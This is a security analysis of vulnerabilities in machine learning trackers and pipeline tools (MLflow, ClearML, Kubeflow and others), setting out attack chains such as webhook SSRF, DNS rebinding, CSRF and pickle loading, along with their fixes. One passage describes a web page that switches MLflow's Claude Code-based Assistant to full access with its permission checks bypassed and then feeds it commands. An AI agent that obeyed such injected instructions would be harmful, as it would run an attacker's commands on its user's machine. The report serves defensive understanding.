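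This attack is nearly the same as CVE-2023-1177, using the same field and a descendant of the same endpoint. The server never checked the address in these requests, so the attacker didn't need a misplaced dot or a fragment, and three years of improvements to the check didn't prevent the attack.

The flaw affected version 3.9.0 and earlier, and version 3.10.0 fixed it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026) gives 11 May 2026 as the flaw's publication date. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-2614*, the server now also validates requests that carry the prompt tag and rejects `file` addresses in them.

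SentinelOne, a security company, also advises operators to search the registry for versions whose source is a local path and remove any suspicious ones. A check on new versions doesn't examine those already in the database, so an attacker who registered a malicious version before the upgrade might still be able to use it.

### Why the flaws recurred

A common explanation is that MLflow interpreted a path one way when checking it and another way when using it. SentinelOne's *CVE-2024-1594* explains one of the fragment flaws this way, and the explanation fits most of the bypasses from 2023 and 2024. The checking code and the file-handling code received the same string but differed in whether they treated a dot as a host, whether they treated `C:/` as a full path, how many times they decoded percent-encoded characters, or whether they ignored the fragment. Each fix removed one of these differences,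 but researchers could keep finding others because URIs have many parts and each operating system has its own rules for paths.

Differences in how MLflow's code interpreted addresses don't explain the most serious flaw of 2023 or its return in 2026. MLflow didn't check the source at all in CVE-2023-1177, and the server skipped the check in CVE-2026-2614. The archive flaws also came from a missing check.

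In most of the server flaws, a user can tell the server where to look for files. The server stores this location, and different code uses it later, perhaps to answer another person's request. Every new feature that creates a model version must check the location, and every feature that reads the files depends on those checks.

A safer design would not accept a storage location from the user. To register the bank's fraud model, the data scientist would supply only the training run's identifier and the model's name, and the server would work out the folder from its own configuration. The server could also save each artifact under a random identifier and keep the user's chosen name in the database. File paths would then contain no text from users, so the server would not need to check them for pairs of dots, fragments or encoded characters.

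This would require users to copy models stored outside MLflow into the server's artifact store before registering them, which they don't have to do now. Someone with a very large model in another bucket might reasonably object. MLflow could let administrators approve particular outside folders, which users could then refer to by short names instead of addresses.

If MLflow continues to accept addresses, it could at least interpret each one only once. The server would decode the address, follow any links between folders to find the final location, and confirm that this was inside an allowed folder. It would then open that location instead of using the user's original text again. Checking the location immediately before opening the file would also protect against bad addresses already in the database, and it would work for both prompts and models. Every name inside an archive needs the same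 check. Python's own library for `tar` files has an option that blocks writing outside the destination folder.

Operators can limit the damage without waiting for a redesign. In their 2023 advisory, MLflow's maintainers recommended restricting who could reach the server and narrowing its cloud permissions to MLflow-related files. The bank could also run the server in a container with no SSH keys or unrelated files on its disk. An attacker who found another traversal flaw would then have less to read, although the server would still need access to the bank's models and its own database password.

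## Forged requests through the server or the user's browser

Restricting who can connect to a tracking server, as MLflow's maintainers advised in 2023, offers less protection when an attacker can get a permitted machine to send the request. An outsider may be unable to connect to a bank's internal systems, but the bank's tracking server and its employees' web browsers can. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) makes the server send the attacker's request, while cross-site request forgery (CSRF) and DNS rebinding use the browser of someone who visits a malicious web page.

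### MLflow webhooks and CVE-2026-2393

An SSRF attack needs a feature that makes the server contact an address supplied by the user. The attacker supplies an internal address, and the system there may respond without requiring a password because the request comes from a machine on its own network. Some features return the response to the attacker, while others discard it.

MLflow has had several flaws of this kind. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-416* (2026) describes one from 2023 that gave access to internal web servers. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-52967* (2025) describes another, fixed in version 3.1.0, in the code that forwards requests to MLflow's gateway. The two disclosed in 2026 involve webhooks.

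A webhook is an address that a program notifies when something happens. According to MLflow's *Webhooks*, the tracking server can notify a webhook when someone registers a model, adds a version or creates an alias. The bank could use a webhook to start automatic tests whenever a data scientist registers a new version of `fraud-model`. MLflow also has a test function, which immediately sends a sample notification and reports the result.

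In CVE-2026-2393, the MLflow server accepted any webhook address and sent requests to it. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting versions before 3.9.0, but its list of affected products runs up to 3.10.0. The list is probably right, because MLflow first checked webhook addresses in 3.10.0, so upgrading only to 3.9.0 would probably not have fixed the flaw.

The official CVSS score of 7.1 assumes that the attacker has an account and that the harm stays within MLflow. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-2393* gives 8.5 because it counts harm to other systems, which seems right since the attack is meant to reach them. Even 8.5 is too low for a default MLflow server, where using webhooks doesn't require an account. Without the account requirement, Red Hat's score would be 9.3, the same as for the flaw that followed.

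### How CVE-2026-64849 got past the new check

Version 3.10.0 accepts only webhook addresses that use HTTPS. The server also rejects a webhook if its host name resolves to any IP address that isn't public, which blocks webhooks to the metadata service. The server repeats this check whenever it sends a notification, which also covers webhooks created before the upgrade.

But the server checked only the address that the user had entered. MLflow's advisory, which the CVE Program record links to, describes how an attacker could exploit this:

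1. The attacker sets up a public HTTPS site and creates a webhook that points to it. The address passes the check.
2. The attacker asks MLflow to test the webhook. The server checks the address again and sends the sample notification.
3. The attacker's site replies with a redirect, a standard response that sends the client on to another address. Here, that is the address of the metadata service.
4. The server follows the redirect without checking the new address, then passes the metadata service's answer back to the attacker.

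An attacker could also exploit MLflow's use of DNS, the system that translates host names into IP addresses. MLflow looked up a host name once to check it and again to connect. An attacker who owned the name could set up its DNS server to return a public address for the check and an internal one for the connection. The advisory calls the redirect the reliable method.

The person who reported the flaw confirmed it on MLflow 3.13.0. They had no cloud server to test, so they put a fake secret in a service on the same machine, and MLflow returned it.

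The attack depended on the test function returning the status code and text of the reply, which it presumably does to help users fix webhooks that don't work. With an ordinary notification, the attacker could have made MLflow contact the metadata service but wouldn't have seen the reply. The text of that reply can include the temporary credentials of the server's cloud role. The attacker can use these from their own computer until they expire, then repeat the attack to get new ones. Arghire reports that attackers were stealing credentials this way in August 2026.

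The theft should fail on an AWS machine that accepts only the newer version of the metadata service, because a redirect can't make MLflow obtain the secret token that this version requires. Blocking the metadata service may not be practical, because the tracking server may need it to get its own storage credentials. Requiring the token doesn't protect the bank's other internal systems, such as an administrative page that anyone on the network can read.

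Some redirects let an attacker change things as well as read them. After an ordinary redirect, MLflow requests a page from the new address. Two less common types, with status codes 307 and 308, make it resend the original data submission to the new address. Some management tools act on such requests without requiring a login. The advisory's examples include stopping a Docker container and shutting down an application built with Spring Boot, a Java framework.

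The CVE Program record at first listed every version before 3.15.0 as affected. An amended description starts the range at 3.3.0 and adds that the flaw doesn't bypass MLflow's built-in login. If the bank had turned that login on, a stranger couldn't have used the test function, because according to MLflow's documentation only administrators can then perform webhook operations.

### The repairs in 3.15.0 and 3.16.0

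In version 3.15.0, the server checks the IP address it has connected to before it sends anything. Each redirect opens a new connection, so the server checks that address too. A second DNS lookup no longer helps the attacker, because the server doesn't rely on the result of the first. The fix avoids the mistake behind many of MLflow's path traversal flaws, where the code checked one version of a path and used another.

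The server still has to decide correctly whether an address is public. In September 2026, MLflow's maintainers added a note about four ways to bypass the fix, all involving IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. An IPv6 address can contain an older IPv4 address, and some networks forward traffic sent to the IPv6 address on to the IPv4 one. MLflow classed some of these IPv6 addresses as public even though the IPv4 address inside was private. Version 3.16.0 extracts the IPv4 address before classifying it. The advisory recommends this version for servers on networks that use IPv6 or translate between the two systems.

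The check also interferes with one of the most natural uses of webhooks, because MLflow won't notify the machine that runs the bank's automatic tests if that machine is internal. The bank can turn on a setting that permits all private addresses, but MLflow warns against using it in production. A setting that approved one internal machine by name would be safer, but the documentation doesn't list one.

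### CSRF and DNS rebinding

An attacker who can't connect to the tracking server may still be able to use the browser of someone who can. Suppose a data scientist logs in to the bank's tracking server, then opens a malicious page in another tab. A script on the page sends the server a request to delete an experiment. If the browser attaches the data scientist's login cookie, the server carries out the request as if the data scientist had made it. This attack is called cross-site request forgery (CSRF), and ClearML had a flaw that allowed it.

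Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script on such a page from reading another site's replies unless that site allows it. Two addresses have the same origin if their scheme, host name and port number all match. The policy doesn't stop browsers from sending many kinds of request, so a forged request can still delete an experiment even if the attacker can't see the reply.

DNS rebinding lets the attacker read the replies as well:

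1. The data scientist visits the attacker's site. The attacker's DNS server gives the site's real address, and the browser loads a page containing a script.
2. The attacker changes the DNS answer for the same host name to the internal address of the tracking server, or to `127.0.0.1`, which always means the user's own machine.
3. The script requests more data from its own site. The browser looks up the name again and connects to the tracking server.
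4. The host name hasn't changed, so the browser treats the reply as coming from the attacker's site and lets the script read it.

The browser doesn't attach the data scientist's cookie for the tracking server, because the request is addressed to the attacker's host name. Rebinding therefore works mainly against servers that don't require a login. HTTPS also hinders rebinding, because the tracking server can't present a valid certificate for the attacker's host name. Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Its *middleware/hostHeaderValidation* documentation says protection against rebinding matters most for servers without authorization or HTTPS, such as those on a developer's own machine.

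MLflow's tracking server was vulnerable to this attack up to version 3.4.0. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-14279 Detail* (2026), a malicious website could read, change and delete experiments. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1656* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.1. Miggo's *CVE-2025-14279* concludes from the patch that the website could use any function that changed the server's data. If the bank's server had no login, those functions would include moving the `champion` alias to a different fraud model.

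Version 3.5.0 fixes the flaw by checking the Host header of each web request, which gives the host name the browser was asked to contact. In a rebinding attack, the header contains the attacker's host name, so the server can reject the request. NIST attributes the flaw to a missing check of the Origin header, which identifies the site whose page started the request. Checking Host is the better defence here, because browsers often omit Origin when a page requests data from its own site.

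MLflow now accepts only local and private hosts by default. MLflow's *Protect Your Tracking Server from Network Exposure* explains how operators can add others, including patterns such as `192.168.*`. According to the release notes on Releasebot, version 3.18.0 made such patterns match only IP addresses. Before that, an attacker could presumably have passed the check with a host name beginning with the same numbers.

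### CVE-2026-2611 and the MLflow Assistant

MLflow 3.9.0 introduced the MLflow Assistant, a panel in the web interface that passes a user's questions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent can look up experiment records, read the user's code and, with permission, edit it. The original bug report, on Vulners, describes the Assistant as a local development feature that accepted requests only from the machine it ran on.

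Any request from a browser on that machine met this condition, whichever site's script had started it. If a user with the Assistant running visited a malicious page, the page could send a request that changed the Assistant's settings to full access. According to MLflow, this setting runs Claude Code with its permission checks bypassed. The page could then send instructions to the agent, which would run commands on the user's computer. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2611* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.6.

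The attack resembles CSRF, but the page didn't need a login cookie because the server only required requests to come from the user's machine. The page didn't need DNS rebinding either. The request was addressed to the user's own machine, so it would have passed a check on the Host header. Only the Origin header would have shown that it came from another site.

MLflow already had an Origin check, but it didn't cover the Assistant. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-2611*, an AI-generated analysis that quotes part of the patch, explains that the check applied to paths beginning with `/api/`, while the Assistant used `/ajax-api/`. Version 3.10.0 added the second prefix to the check. The flaw affected only version 3.9.0, but an attack could have exposed much more than experiment records. With full access, the agent can read any file that the server's account can read, which on a data scientist's laptop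 may include SSH keys and cloud credentials.

### Why a private address gave little protection

A server that listens only on `127.0.0.1` accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, but those programs usually include a browser, which runs scripts from every site its user visits. A private network has the same weakness on a larger scale, because every employee's browser is inside it. A rebinding attack would look to the bank's firewall like an ordinary connection from an employee's laptop to the tracking server.

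Versions 3.3.0 to 3.4.0 had both the rebinding flaw and webhooks that accepted any address, so the attacks could in principle have been combined. An attacker's website could have used an employee's browser to create and test a webhook on a cloud server that the attacker couldn't reach directly. The server would have fetched its own cloud credentials from the metadata service, and the website's script could have read them in the reply.

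A proxy can undermine a local-only rule even without a malicious website. If the bank put a proxy on the same machine as MLflow, every request the proxy forwarded would arrive from that machine, including requests from colleagues elsewhere. This is probably why the Assistant began rejecting forwarded requests in version 3.18.0.

Keeping a server private is still worthwhile. The attacks on CVE-2026-64849 that Arghire describes targeted cloud-hosted servers, and an attacker can't use a server's webhooks without being able to send it requests. The browser attacks also depend more on luck, because someone must visit the malicious page while a vulnerable server is running, and the attacker must guess the server's address, although the address is easy to guess for a laptop that uses MLflow's usual port.

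Requiring a login would have stopped the rebinding attack, but it wouldn't reliably stop CSRF. A server that requires a login therefore still needs to check which site a request came from.

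## Flaws in ClearML and other open-source trackers

ClearML's server could require a login, but until 2024 it had no protection against cross-site request forgery (CSRF). In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Operations* disclosed this flaw and five others, and showed how an attacker could combine them to run code on data scientists' computers. ClearML has since fixed at least three of the six and partly fixed a fourth, although vulnerability databases disagree about which flaws these are.

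ClearML does much the same work as MLflow, but its server has more parts. An API server handles requests from programs and browsers, a web server serves the web interface, and a file server stores artifacts by default. A MongoDB database holds the user accounts. Data scientists use a Python client library, as they do with MLflow. ClearML calls a training run a task.

| CVE | Part of ClearML | Flaw | Repair |
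|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-24590 | Python client | Loads a pickle when a user opens an artifact | Hash check in client 1.14.3 |
| CVE-2024-24591 | Python client | Saves a dataset's files wherever the dataset specifies | Client 1.14.2 |
| CVE-2024-24592 | File server | Accepts requests from anyone | Server 1.16.0 |
| CVE-2024-24593 | API server | Accepts forged requests (CSRF) | Probably server 1.14.1 |
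| CVE-2024-24594 | Web server | Runs scripts in debug samples (XSS) | Optional setting that blocks scripts |
| CVE-2024-24595 | MongoDB database | Stores passwords as plain text | None listed, but operators can supply hashed passwords |

### Flaws in the Python client

A data scientist who wants a colleague's artifact from ClearML calls the client's `get` function, which downloads and loads the file. Many ClearML artifacts are pickles, so an attacker who could upload an artifact to the project could run code on the computer of anyone who opened it. OSV's *CVE-2024-24590* (2024) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.0 and lists client versions 0.17.0 to 1.14.2 as affected.

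HiddenLayer's first attempt to exploit this failed because ClearML's upload function stored the location of the researchers' pickle in a second pickle, although plain text would have been enough. The client loaded the second pickle to find the first. The researchers therefore wrote a script that bypassed the upload function and replaced the second pickle with their malicious one.

The other client flaw concerns ClearML datasets, which can contain links to files stored elsewhere, along with the path where the client should save each one. The client didn't confine that path to the dataset's folder, so an attacker who could upload or change a dataset could write a file anywhere the victim's account could write. The victim only had to use a function that downloads the files, such as the one that merges several datasets. A link could also point to a file already on the victim's computer, which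 the client would then copy to a folder the attacker chose, perhaps one that outsiders can read.

ClearML fixed this in client version 1.14.2, but a similar flaw appeared in `safe_extract`, a function that unpacks archives. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-8917* (2025), the function mishandled links inside an archive. An archive can contain a link that sits in the destination folder but points outside it, followed by a file whose path goes through the link. The path looks harmless because it contains no `../`, but the operating system follows the link and writes the file outside the folder. Version 2.0.2 fixed the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-8917* (2025) gives it a score of only 5.8, on the assumption that the attacker already has extensive permissions and the victim does something to trigger the attack.

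### Flaws in the server

Before version 1.16.0, ClearML's file server did not authenticate any request, so anyone who could connect to it could download, upload, change or delete any user's files. ClearML's security guide acknowledges that this was true even if the operator had turned on the web login. The bank's staff would have seen a login page and could reasonably have assumed that it protected their models too.

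If an attacker changed a file in this way, ClearML's web pages still showed the old size and checksum. An attacker could therefore have added malicious code to a model the bank had already checked, and ordinary users would have seen no sign of it. HiddenLayer also points out that strangers could use the server to host malware or stolen data, which might cause legal trouble for its owner.

The CSRF flaw affected every endpoint of the API server. A malicious page could use a visitor's login to change data and settings or add people to projects. GCVE's *CVE-2024-24593* (2024) lists a score of 9.6 from HiddenLayer and 8.8 from NVD. The scores differ because only HiddenLayer's counts harm to systems other than ClearML.

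The XSS flaw involved debug samples, which are images and other examples that users attach to a task to show its progress. A user could supply a web address instead of uploading an image. If the address ended in `.html`, ClearML marked the page as safe and displayed it, and any script on the page ran in the browser of whoever opened the debug samples tab.

The open-source server also stored passwords as plain text in its MongoDB database, which had no access control. Outsiders can't connect to the database by default, so an attacker would first need access to the server. They could then read every user's email address and password, and try those passwords on the users' other accounts.

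### How HiddenLayer combined the flaws

ClearML's file server let anyone overwrite a file if they knew its location. Each task's files were in a folder whose name ended with the task's identifier, a long string that was impractical to guess. The web pages showed the identifier only to users who could see the task, so an attacker with an ordinary account could find the identifiers of their own tasks but not those in other people's workspaces.

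Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) gave the attacker access to the workspace. HiddenLayer made a web page with a form that invited the researchers' account to a ClearML workspace. When a logged-in user opened the page, it submitted the form automatically, the browser attached the user's cookie, and ClearML sent the invitation. HiddenLayer suggests that an attacker could put the form in a blog post of ClearML tips, which would mostly attract ClearML users.

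From inside the workspace, the attacker could read the task identifiers and replace the team's files, or upload new artifacts and datasets. The attacker could also use the XSS flaw to spread the attack, by uploading a debug sample whose script repeated the CSRF attack in the browser of everyone who viewed it, adding the attacker to more workspaces. Only the first victim had to visit a malicious website, since the others could be attacked when they viewed new results in a workspace they trusted.

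The last step was to wait for someone to open a malicious artifact. HiddenLayer's test pickle only sent the researchers' server a record of who opened it, on which device and when. A real attacker could have copied the data scientist's SSH keys or cloud credentials.

HiddenLayer searched for ClearML servers on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and got 179 results. Of the servers it could reach, 19% had no login, and some others let anyone register. The search didn't count servers on private networks, which the CSRF attack could also reach. HiddenLayer demonstrated this attack but had not observed anyone using it. GCVE's entry for the CSRF flaw includes a June 2025 assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which records no exploitation.

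### What the hash check protects against

ClearML's *Version 1.14* lists a hash check for pickle files in client version 1.14.3 as the fix for CVE-2024-24590. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and even a small change to the file produces a different one. ClearML already stored a hash for each artifact, which is why the web pages still showed the old one after an attacker changed the file. The new client presumably hashes the downloaded pickle and refuses to load it if the result doesn't match the stored hash.

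Checking the model file's hash is a good defence against the file-server attack. A stranger who replaced the bank's fraud model on the file server would not change the hash in ClearML's records, so the client would detect the mismatch. The check was especially useful in early 2024 because the file server was still open to anyone.

But a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, not that the pickle is safe or its author trustworthy. A dishonest contractor with a ClearML account could upload a malicious pickle in the ordinary way, and ClearML would record the correct hash for it. HiddenLayer's script created a new task through the API and uploaded a pickle to it, so a version that also supplied the right hash would probably still work. An attacker who could edit an existing artifact's record could replace both the file and the hash.

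The check also did not cover pickled DataFrames, the tables used in the pandas library, until client version 2.1.6 in 2026, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github clearml/clearml v2.1.6*. A bank that upgraded to 1.14.3 in 2024 could still have had an unchecked pickle in a table of payments.

OSV nevertheless lists CVE-2024-24590 as fixed in 1.14.3. The listing is fair if the flaw was the client's failure to notice that someone had replaced a file. ClearML fixed that implementation flaw, but the CVE's description covers any "maliciously uploaded artifact". The hash check can't prevent that broader attack, so most of the inherent flaw remains.

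ClearML also lets users rely less on pickle. NewReleases' *github allegroai/clearml v1.16.5* describes a setting, introduced in late 2024, that controls whether the client pickles artifacts by default when uploading them. This can reduce how many pickles a team produces, but since it applies to uploads, it probably doesn't stop a client from loading a pickle that someone else uploaded. MLflow's settings for blocking pickles are stronger because they apply when a model is loaded.

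### Which flaws ClearML has fixed

ClearML's file server remained open for months after the disclosure, although HiddenLayer thanked the company for resolving the issues "well within the 90-day window". That was true of the two client flaws. In a ClearML support thread, *Hi Everyone, Does Anybody Now If The Latest Release 1.15 Is Still*, a user asked when a fix for the file server would arrive. ClearML's staff expected it in version 1.15.1 within a couple of weeks, then moved it to 1.16.0 and blamed testing problems for further delay. A later reply gives the release date as 26 June. One staff member had described the flaw as "not a major issue" and said that the enterprise version always had authentication.

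Tenable, a security company, scores the same flaw 9.8. The staff member was probably thinking of servers on private networks, since they first asked whether the user had exposed the file server to the internet. Even on a private network, any employee who knew where the files were could have replaced another team's models.

Since version 1.16.0, ClearML's file server has required a token. This can stop image plots from loading if the file server and the web server are on different domains, because the browser doesn't send the login cookie to the file server's domain. ClearML recommends sending file requests through the web server. An operator can also turn authentication off, which is quicker but allows access to the file server without a token again.

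Databases disagree more about this fix than about any other. Tenable's *ClearML < 1.16.0 Unauthenticated File Access* (2025) lists 1.16.0 as the fixed version, as ClearML does, although its scanner checks only the version number the server reports. GCVE's copy of the official record (2024) still lists every version as affected. HiddenLayer last edited its records for the CSRF and password flaws in February 2024, so it may never have updated this one after the fix came out.

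Mend's *CVE-2024-24592* (2024) makes a more dangerous error by attributing the file-server flaw to the Python client and recommending an upgrade of the client to 1.14.3. If the bank followed this advice, its scanner would stop reporting the flaw while the file server still accepted requests from anyone. Safety, which tracks flaws in Python packages, also wrongly lists the CSRF and password flaws under versions of the client.

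For the CSRF flaw, the official record lists server versions up to 1.14.1 as affected, which implies a fix in 1.14.2, but ClearML's notes for the 1.14 series contain no server version 1.14.2. According to the notes, version 1.14.1 set the login cookie's `SameSite` option to `Lax` by default, so a browser usually doesn't attach the cookie when another site submits a form. ClearML didn't link this change to the CVE, but it is probably the fix, and the record is probably wrong by one version.

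The setting applies only to requests from other sites. A malicious script running inside ClearML's own pages could still send requests with the user's cookie, so the spread through debug samples might have survived the change. MITRE's *CVE-2024-24594* (2024) lists that XSS flaw in all versions of the web server and gives no fix. ClearML's configuration guide now describes a setting that blocks scripts supplied by users. An administrator can leave the choice to each user or enforce the setting for everyone, but enforcing it stops ClearML from displaying debug samples.

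The severity of the XSS flaw is also disputed. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-24594* (2024) shows its score falling from 9.9 to 5.4 nine days after publication. The lower score may be reasonable for a script that runs in one browser, but it doesn't account for HiddenLayer's finding that the script could spread the attack to everyone on the server.

The password flaw is the one least clearly fixed. GCVE's *CVE-2024-24595* (2024) gives no fixed version, while Safety lists only versions up to 1.14.2 as affected. ClearML's notes for the 1.14 series don't mention a change to password storage. According to its configuration guide, administrators can enter hashed passwords, which an attacker can't easily reverse, but the guide's first example uses plain text with hashing turned off. An operator who follows that example should assume that the server still stores readable passwords.

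ClearML's release notes name the CVE for the dataset flaw and, like OSV's *CVE-2024-24591* (2024), give 1.14.2 as the fixed version. Wiz's *CVE-2024-24591*, an AI-generated entry, lists no fix but advises readers to upgrade beyond 1.14.1. Safety excludes 1.14.1 from the affected range, although its description gives 1.14.2 as the fixed version. ClearML's release notes and documentation are a better guide to its flaws than any one database, although they sometimes leave out the CVE.

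### Later flaws in ClearML Enterprise

The enterprise version of ClearML did not have the open file server, but it was vulnerable to XSS. *ClearML dataset upload XSS vulnerability* (2025), from Cisco's security research group Talos, describes CVE-2024-39272, which affected Enterprise Server 3.22.5-1533. An attacker with an account could upload an HTML file as part of a dataset. When another user opened the file in ClearML, that user's browser ran the scripts in it.

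The script could read ClearML's data in the browser's local storage, where websites keep information between visits. Cisco Talos found that the data could include secrets for storage providers such as Amazon S3. If a data scientist at the bank opened the file, the attacker might be able to read the bank's bucket without using ClearML again. Cisco Talos scored the flaw 9.0 and reported it on 25 November 2024. ClearML released a patch on 20 December.

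The recommended fix is to make the browser download HTML files instead of displaying them, which a server can do by adding one header to its reply. Cisco Talos warns that the more obvious solution, removing scripts from uploaded files, could interfere with the training data. For example, a team training a model to recognise malicious web pages would need the scripts intact.

cvelogic's *clear clearml_server CVE Vulnerabilities* lists an earlier stored XSS flaw, CVE-2023-6778, in ClearML server versions before 1.13.0. ClearML had three XSS disclosures between December 2023 and February 2025, and the last two involved user-supplied pages. Never displaying users' HTML on ClearML's own site would have prevented those two.

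The second enterprise flaw, CVE-2024-43779, let a user read a disabled vault by sending a specially written request. Vaults can hold credentials, and disabling one evidently hid its contents without deleting them. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-43779* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 7.7. If the bank had disabled a vault holding a storage key it no longer needed, but had never cancelled the key with the storage provider, the attacker could still use it. Cisco Talos reports that ClearML has patched both flaws.

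### Weave and ZenML

In late 2024, JFrog publicised 22 flaws in 15 open-source machine learning projects. TechRadar's *Open source machine learning systems are highly vulnerable to security threats* describes several, including one in Weave, a Weights & Biases toolkit for tracking and visualising a model's results.

The Weave flaw, CVE-2024-7340, is another path traversal. Weave did not properly check the file paths that users sent it, so a user with few permissions could read files anywhere on the server's disk. Those files could include an administrator's API key, a secret that identifies its owner to the server. The user could then act as an administrator by sending that key with their own requests.

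Reading one file could be enough to take control, as with the SSH key that Protect AI's researchers read through MLflow. An operator who discovers such a flaw should install the patch and replace every key stored on the server, because an attacker may already have copied the keys.

ZenML Cloud, the managed version of the pipeline tool ZenML, had a flaw that let a user with minimal access raise their own permissions and then read restricted secrets or model files. TechRadar adds that the attacker might also be able to alter pipelines. As with ClearML's vault flaw, the user has a legitimate account but the server fails to enforce its limits, so requiring a login doesn't prevent either attack.

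Deep Lake, a database for AI applications rather than an experiment tracker, had a flaw very similar to one in MLflow. When Deep Lake received a request to import an outside dataset, it put text from the request into an operating-system command without sanitizing it, so an attacker could add their own commands (CVE-2024-6507). MLflow handled a model's list of required packages the same way.

### Mistakes that recur across separate projects

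The separate teams that wrote these tools made several of the same mistakes. The most common is accepting a file path from a user without confining it to the right folder. MLflow, ClearML and Weave all did this, and JFrog also found weak path checks in Mage AI, a tool for data pipelines. MLflow and ClearML also had flaws in how they handled archives, and ClearML's was in a function its developers had written to unpack them safely.

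Experiment trackers are particularly prone to this mistake because they mainly move files between users. Storing files under random identifiers would help on the server, but the Python client would still need to check paths because it has to save the files under recognisable names on a user's computer.

Trackers also tend to treat a stored file as safe if it appears to come from a colleague. MLflow and ClearML both loaded pickle files that users had uploaded, and both displayed users' content in web pages without sanitizing it. In each case, someone with permission to upload a file could run code on another user's computer or in their browser, which is especially serious on a server where anyone can register.

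Many of MLflow's worst flaws exposed files on the tracking server, which an operator can isolate in a container. The two ClearML client flaws of 2024 instead endangered the computers of data scientists who downloaded files. The bank would have to protect every laptop and training machine, and those machines need access to payment data.

According to TechRadar, JFrog's analysis identified MLflow as the most vulnerable open-source machine learning platform. Vulnerability counts partly reflect how closely researchers have looked. Many of MLflow's CVEs, for example, are bypasses of earlier fixes. ClearML has far fewer CVEs, but HiddenLayer found six flaws in a few months of research, including a file server with no authentication. Fewer disclosed flaws are therefore weak evidence that a less popular tracker is safer.

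## Code execution in Kubeflow and other pipeline services

An attacker who wants to run code through an experiment tracker usually has to exploit a flaw or get a victim to load a malicious file. On a pipeline service, the attacker only needs permission to submit a pipeline, and some services accept pipelines from anyone who can connect.

### From a Python definition to running containers

Suppose the bank retrains its fraud model every night with Kubeflow Pipelines. A data scientist writes each step as a Python function, such as one that cleans the payment records and one that trains the model, then writes another function that connects the steps. According to Kubeflow's *Compile a Pipeline*, the data scientist must compile this definition into a YAML file before submitting it. In Kubeflow's overview of the process, the data scientist sends the file to an API server, which records the run.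 Argo, a workflow tool for Kubernetes, then runs each step in a container.

A pipeline's configuration sets the container image for each step. The image packages a program with the software it needs. The API server can check that the configuration is a valid pipeline, but not whether a step will train a model or copy payment records to an outsider. Both involve reading data and sending it over a network, so blocking suspicious commands would also block ordinary work.

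JFrog describes the ability to run code through Kubeflow and other pipeline services as remote code execution "as a feature". The flaw is inherent, and the vendor can limit the danger only by controlling who may submit pipelines and what their containers can reach.

### Open defaults in Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow

In August 2024, JFrog reported that Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow, in their default configurations, let anyone with network access run code on them. MLRun and Metaflow are open-source tools for building and running machine learning pipelines.

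Maintainers usually reply that such services belong on a completely trusted network, or that operators should add their own login, for example with a proxy that rejects unauthenticated requests. JFrog thinks neither is likely to happen, because many users install the platform on their local network and expect it to have access control built in. Attackers have exploited thousands of Ray servers, which supports JFrog's view.

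The maintainers reasonably point out that large companies already have login systems and may not want separate passwords for each tool. A service could support those systems and still refuse jobs from other machines until the operator either connects one or deliberately turns authentication off.

According to JFrog, most of these gaps never get a CVE. The bank's scanner could therefore report no known flaws in a pipeline service that lets anyone on the network run code.

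### Kubeflow's namespaces and logins

Cloud Native Now's *Kubeflow’s Graduation Is a Vote for Kubernetes as the AI Control Plane* traces Kubeflow to Google in 2017, where it began as a way to run TensorFlow on Kubernetes. Kubeflow now also includes notebooks, model tuning and a model registry, which users reach through a central dashboard. CERN uses Kubeflow as its main machine learning platform.

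Several teams can share one Kubeflow installation because each gets its own namespace, a section of a Kubernetes cluster with its own permissions. According to Kubeflow's *Profiles and Namespaces*, each namespace has one owner, who can let contributors view or modify its contents. If a bank's fraud and marketing teams had separate namespaces, a marketing analyst could run any code in the marketing namespace but shouldn't be able to change the fraud team's pipelines.

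Kubeflow's dashboard uses namespaces to decide what a user may do, but it doesn't check who the user is. That check depends on how each organisation installs the platform. The project's own bundle, Kubeflow Community Distribution, includes outside components for this, such as the login tools Dex and oauth2-proxy and the network software Istio. According to Charmhub's documentation for Charmed Kubeflow, a packaged version of the platform, the browser sends its cookie to a gateway at the entrance to the cluster. After the gateway checks the cookie, a `kubeflow-userid` header identifies the user to the service behind it.

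This arrangement is safe only if nobody can bypass the gateway. *Kubeflow Security Audit* (Korczynski and Korczynski, 2025) found that Katib, which tunes models' settings, and the notebook backend both accepted any request with a username in the header. An attacker who could connect to either service directly could impersonate another user by putting that person's username in the header. Katib then checks with Kubernetes whether the named user may perform the action, but this doesn't stop an attacker who names someone with the required permission.

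Auditors from the security firm Ada Logics rated this flaw critical, but they ran out of time to finish assessing it and warned that the severity could change significantly. Many services trust a header set by a gateway, so the danger depends on whether someone already running code in the cluster can reach Katib or the notebook backend without going through the gateway. The auditors listed 19 parts of a test installation that had no network policy (rules for which connections Kubernetes allows). The list included Dex and oauth2-proxy but not Katib or the notebook backend, so existing rules may have blocked the attack. Kubeflow's 26.03 release corrected the policies for Dex and oauth2-proxy.

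Korczynski and Korczynski recommend that each service check a secret, such as a token, and take the username from it. This would stop an attacker from forging a header, but not from using a stolen token. OSV's *CVE-2026-47237* (2026), published in July, describes a flaw that let a contributor in any namespace steal the tokens of anyone who used the dashboard or Kubeflow's APIs. The contributor role had too many permissions over Istio, presumably enough to redirect other people's requests. If the bank had set Kubeflow to create a profile automatically for each new user, every user would have had the permissions needed for the attack. The marketing analyst could then have taken over a fraud analyst's account and data.

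The flaw, which scores 8.0, affected the official installation files and most other packaged versions of Kubeflow. Version 26.03-rc.1 of the Community Distribution fixes it.

### Attacks through exposed dashboards

Attackers used Kubeflow to run their own programs years before these disclosures, without needing a software flaw. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) reports an attack on tens of Kubernetes clusters that April. Microsoft found the same cryptocurrency-mining container image on many clusters, most of which ran Kubeflow. Machines used for machine learning attract cryptocurrency miners because they are often powerful and may have GPUs.

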